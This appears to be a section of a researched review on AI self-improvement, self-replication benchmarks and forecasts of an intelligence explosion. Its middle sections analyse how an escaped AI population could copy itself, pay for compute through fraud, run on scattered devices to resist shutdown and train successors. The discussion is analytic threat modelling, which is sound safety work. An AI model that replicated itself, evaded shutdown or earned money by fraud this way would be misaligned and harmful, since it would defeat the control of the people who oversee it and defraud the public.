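Salvaggio's objection starts from the question of what the "self" is. An improvement loop needs a signal that separates better from worse, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. Salvaggio argues that progress on tasks a computer can grade, such as programming and mathematics, doesn't show progress in the other skills that self-improvement requires. Agents running the same model also tend to settle on the same ideas. Salvaggio compares such a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left.

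As evidence, Salvaggio describes an experiment with unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. AI agents received the papers' research questions and had to design, run and evaluate their own studies, which the researchers then graded. The agents handled the engineering, but they did not take feedback and kept going with approaches that had obviously failed. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best agent chose experiments better than human experts did, but their tasks came with quick, clear scores. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to work out for themselves what would answer the research question.

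A company's improvement loop, however, takes in information from outside the model. Experiments show whether a method works, customers find the model's weaknesses, and staff suggest new directions when the agents get stuck. This feedback could let progress accelerate, though it makes "self-improvement" a slightly misleading name. An independent model would have a harder time because it would have to find its own feedback, with far fewer experiments and nobody to tell it that it was going wrong.

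### Tests of independent operation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the component skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, getting a copy running on that computing power, and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks scores on 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

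The best models did well on simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and compute, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete many actions in sequence. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, and a single failure ended the attempt, it would pass all four only 13 per cent of the time. A model that could recover from its mistakes would do much better, so recovery may matter more than the average score. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself outside the tests, or that it would try to. The institute had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

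*SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) set a stricter standard, counting self-replication only if the copy worked, persisted and could replicate in different computing environments. It graded replication and persistence separately. The models it tested had trouble keeping track of context and making decisions when several agents were involved.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares the RepliBench study with a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues that reported successful self-replication. RepliBench covers many separate tasks, while Pan and colleagues tested a few longer scenarios. The review rates Pan and colleagues' result as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and the RepliBench result as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study showed a model replicating without human help for a sustained period against a realistic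 series of obstacles.

More recent models have gone further. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether small models could spread across cheap consumer devices. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process in a simplified test, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

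This is the strongest published evidence that models can multiply, because it covers the whole process instead of separate skills. But the test was simplified. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the researchers had removed some of the security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of self-replicating models to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

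These tests measured whether a model could survive and multiply, not whether it could make a better model once it was on its own.

### How much computing an independent population could get

At a doubling time of three days, one copy would become a million in about two months, if there were enough suitable devices. But cheap devices have very little computing power. If each performed 10¹¹ operations a second, a million of them would together match about 100 H100s. A model with 9 billion weights would generate at most five or six tokens a second on such a device, and fewer if slow memory held it back.

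Renting would supply far more. In 2024, METR analyzed independent AI populations, a scenario it called rogue replication, and found no decisive barrier to their reaching a large scale. In one of its examples, such a population earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year from fraud. If it earned $300 million and spent all of it renting H100s at $2 an hour each, it could run about 17,000 of them all year. The table compares this with the computing available to the industry at the end of 2025.

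| Source of computing | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| A million cheap consumer devices | 100 |
| Chips rented for $300 million a year | 17,000 |
| OpenAI's final training runs | 87,000 |
| All of OpenAI's research and development | 870,000 |
| All the world's AI chips | 15 million |

The two OpenAI figures are based on 5 and 50 per cent of the chips the company had at the end of 2025. They overstate what it used during the year, because its stock was growing.

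At the cautious estimate of five copies per chip for a model with 10¹¹ active weights, 17,000 chips could run 85,000 copies, which might do the work of 46,000 to 460,000 people. METR's conclusion about scale is therefore plausible as far as computing is concerned, provided that the copies could earn the money and find someone to rent them the chips.

For training, the comparison is less favourable. To match a year of OpenAI's final training runs, the population would have to use all its chips for about five years and could not run any copies in the meantime. It would also need chips for experiments, which at OpenAI use far more computing than the final runs.

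The population could train a single model of moderate size. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 10¹¹ active weights needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to learn from 30 trillion tokens. 17,000 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed could perform them in about six weeks. But this assumes that all the chips are in one place with a fast network, and that the population already has the data and knows what to train.

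### Why slow links hurt training more

Copies of a trained model hardly need to communicate with each other. If a model fits on one machine, that machine can run it without data from any other, and the text it sends and receives uses very little internet bandwidth.

A model too large for one machine runs more slowly when it is split across machines connected by the internet. Suppose 20 machines each hold one-twentieth of the model, and passing results from each machine to the next takes 0.05 seconds. Each token then takes 1 second, compared with 0.02 seconds in the earlier examples. The machines can work on other copies of the model while they wait, so total output falls less than the speed of each copy.

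Training requires much more communication. In the usual method, many machines hold the same model, and each uses its own share of the data to work out how the weights should change. They must then average those changes before the next step, or their models drift apart. For a model with 10¹¹ weights, at two bytes per weight, one set of changes is 200 gigabytes. Uploading it at 100 megabits a second takes almost four and a half hours. If each step covers 60 million tokens, training on 30 trillion tokens takes 500,000 steps, and sending the changes alone would take about 250 years.

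Researchers have greatly reduced this problem by exchanging changes less often. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With eight groups, DiLoCo produced a model as good as one trained in the usual way while using 500 times less communication. In the example above, the time spent sending changes would fall from 250 years to about six months.

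Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Thirty providers supplied the computers, and up to 14 machines on three continents worked at the same time. They spent 83 to 96 per cent of the time computing instead of waiting for one another, so distance alone no longer prevents training. But the run took about 6 × 10²² operations, 300 times fewer than the moderate-sized model above, and each machine was a powerful server.

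Training with DiLoCo still takes a lot of memory. A machine usually stores about 16 bytes per weight during training, which covers the weight, the latest change to it and a record of past changes. A model with 10¹¹ weights therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, or the full memory of 20 H100s, at every location that trains the whole model. Dividing the model among small devices would bring back the constant communication that DiLoCo avoids. An AI population on household devices could therefore run small models, but training a large one would be extremely hard.

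Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. Much of the work is running a model on practice tasks and scoring the results, which each machine can do alone. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. As companies put more of their computing into reinforcement learning, more of training can tolerate slow links. But the machines still need regular copies of the updated weights, and computing those updates requires powerful chips close together.

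### Surviving, multiplying and improving

An independent model could survive without improving. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and runs five copies, each copy costs 40 cents an hour, so it would not have to earn much to cover its rent. The difficulty is doing so reliably for months. A company that noticed an unauthorised copy of its model might shut it down, but many copies on machines with different owners would be harder to remove.

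As a model's copies multiplied, they would need more income to pay for computing or more machines they could use for free. The first thousand copies might find plenty of paid work, but the millionth would compete with all the others and with AI companies that sell better models. Copies that spread without paying for machines would run out of suitable devices. Either way, initially exponential growth would level off unless the copies found new sources of income or computing.

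To become more capable, the population would have to do AI research with a small fraction of a leading company's resources. Its 17,000 rented chips are about 2 per cent of what OpenAI had for research and development. In the simple model of self-improving software, the pace of progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power λ. If both started with the same AI model, the population would improve about 50 times more slowly than the company if λ is 1, and about seven times more slowly if λ is 0.5. A first doubling of efficiency that took the company a month would take the population about seven months to four years. If *r* is above 1, the population's progress could still accelerate eventually, but the company would be far ahead by then.

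The population could improve much faster by switching to better models whenever companies publicly released their weights. Its progress would then depend on those companies' chips, money and staff, none of which it controlled. A government or company could also end the shortage of computing by giving an escaped model a data centre, but the model would then depend on that government or company.

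## Forecasts and expert surveys

Nobody can yet measure whether software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, so any estimate of the probability relies on judgement. Researchers have collected such judgements through simulations, interviews and forecasting panels, and some well-known people have published their own. Many of these estimates concern different questions, even though they look comparable.

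### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how much progress would follow once a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It doesn't forecast when AI will automate AI research. The estimate assumes that the company's compute stays fixed and that nobody pauses to check on safety, and it depends mainly on three uncertain inputs.

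| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The model draws values from these ranges many times and compares the resulting progress with the recent pace, counting gains from both software and compute.

| Progress, at the recent pace | Squeezed into a year or less | Squeezed into four months or less |
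|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60 and 20 per cent, and ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

The evidence for the initial speed-up comes largely from very small surveys. Five researchers gave a single overall figure for how much AI progress would speed up. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14. In other interviews, researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would make them 40 per cent slower. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, that implies a weight on compute of about 0.22, roughly half the weight implied by Greenblatt's guess.

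The median for *r* depends on several judgements. Davidson and Houlden start from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable, then lower it to 1.2 because compute is fixed and ideas will get harder to find. Their first step doubles the starting value, and multiplying it by 1.5 instead would lower the final median to about 0.9, below the threshold for acceleration.

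The limits of software are the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They add further gains from better data and from learning methods that a brain can't use.

Three years of progress could happen in one year without continued acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of recent progress, so with compute fixed, software has to make six years' worth of gains in a year. A sixfold initial speed-up achieves that even if the pace never rises again, and about 60 per cent of their range for the initial speed-up lies above six. If the initial speed-up is eightfold, their median, the first year brings four years of progress at a constant pace, or about one and a half if *r* is 0.6. Ten years of progress in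 four months would need software to improve 60 times as fast as before. No initial speed-up in their range is that large, so this would require further acceleration. Part of the 60 per cent therefore describes a single large jump in speed, which would be alarming but is not an intelligence explosion in the sense used here.

### What AI researchers say in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Of those interviewed, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers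 raised technical doubts that growth would be explosive.

Participants named compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who raised compute expected engineers to overcome the shortage by scaling up, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. In ten interviews, participants also mentioned scarce compute as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries.

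These counts show which worries are common, but they are a poor guide to the share of the field that holds them. Someone who didn't mention compute may still think it matters. Field and colleagues recruited ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and another seven because they had written about the subject.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the difference, company researchers said they had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed, and academics said that talk of an intelligence explosion could make a colleague look like a crank. Sceptics added that companies need to impress investors. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a similar split between people who see AI's role in research as a step towards full automation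 and those who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

All of this predates the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But this is an opinion about policy, which someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance could reasonably hold.

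In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They consider a software explosion consistent with the evidence but call the evidence on compute mixed. The group is notable for including senior people from universities and competing companies, but the paper is their joint position, not a survey of expert opinion.

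### Forecasts of a defined event

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median probability was 20 per cent among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8 per cent among ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting tournaments.

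Both groups then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5 per cent. Most of the gap therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would become that good at research. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. The experts' median probability for each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, was more than 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' was less than 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

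The medians could easily have come out differently, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The question is also stricter than it looks, because the two years must end before 2029. As of late 2026, little time remains for a threefold pace to begin.

Larger panels have a poor record of predicting the speed of AI progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the leap was less dramatic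 than it looks in percentages. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

This is a reason to suspect that the dates the same people gave for capable AI are too late. It is weaker evidence about whether AI research will accelerate itself, because a model can do far better than expected on programming problems without its successors arriving any sooner.

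Wording can also change what a survey appears to show. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after a critic objected, in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, that LEAP had not asked anyone for a probability.

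### Individual forecasts

Anthropic's Jack Clark published one of the most widely quoted forecasts, *Automating AI Research*, in May 2026. He argues mostly from benchmarks. AI had nearly mastered tests of fixing real software and reproducing published research, but it achieved only about half as much as human experts when refining small models. Clark doubts that AI can yet produce radical new ideas, but thinks it may not need to, because most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks.

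In November 2026, several people published forecasts of very capable AI within a few years. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts saying that superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Dwarkesh Patel had expected it to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now puts AI that matches the best human AI researchers at most a couple of years away.

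Patel relies mainly on AI's sudden success in mathematics, but also argues that AI research is an easier target than mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mostly care whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published later that month, Patel still accepts that weak learning abilities make today's models less productive.

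Two more forecasts come from Patel's interviews. In *Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, considers what could happen within a year if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind debates Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Toby Ord, whose theorem about generation times implies that infinite growth is harder to reach, also doubts that self-improvement will cause an explosion.

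| Forecaster | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | End of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI capable of taking over the world, with science moving twice as fast | 2038 | 50% |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | 2030 | Expects it |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | November 2027 | 1 in 3 |
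| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | End of 2028 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | End of 2028 | Over 50% |

Some of these views have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. During 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By November he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would automate the whole research process in 2027. An estimate that moves by more than a year in three months is not precise, even if new evidence justified the change.

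### Different definitions or different views of compute?

One person could hold both Clark's 60 per cent forecast and Erdil's 20 per cent forecast, because they cover different events with the same deadline. Clark's requires only that AI could do the research unaided, even if progress does not accelerate, while Erdil's requires an explosion and its result. The two forecasts are consistent if about a third of the cases in which AI automates research lead to an explosion before 2029.

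Definitions also make Erdil sound more sceptical than he is. In the debate he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance, over the next three years, of a software-only explosion that might bring ten years of progress in about six months. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model gives a 12 to 18 per cent chance of that much progress in six months, but only once AI has fully automated research. Erdil's estimate has no such condition, so he thinks this outcome is at least as likely as their model implies.

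The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is more substantial, because their probabilities for the same event differ by at least 30 percentage points. Erdil attributes most of the gap to how likely each of them thinks an explosion is with compute and real-world data roughly fixed. He thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence, though he doesn't claim that a shortage of chips would certainly prevent an explosion. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as the need for vast amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated research.

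Ord has a different concern about compute, that its growth may slow as companies run out of existing chip-making capacity to redirect to AI. This would delay capable AI whether or not software could later improve by itself. Ord's 80 per cent range for transformative AI runs from about three years to more than a century, so he too gives it roughly a one in ten chance of arriving by mid-2029.

Ord's other main reason for doubt is that AI research may depend on having rare creative ideas and choosing the right questions, and current systems have not shown they can do either. Clark and Patel think persistence and recombining known ideas could be enough. Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed similarly distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

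None of the surveys shows how much each disagreement contributes across the field. A survey could measure this by asking the same people how likely an explosion is after full automation, first if the stock of chips stays fixed and then if it grows as companies plan.
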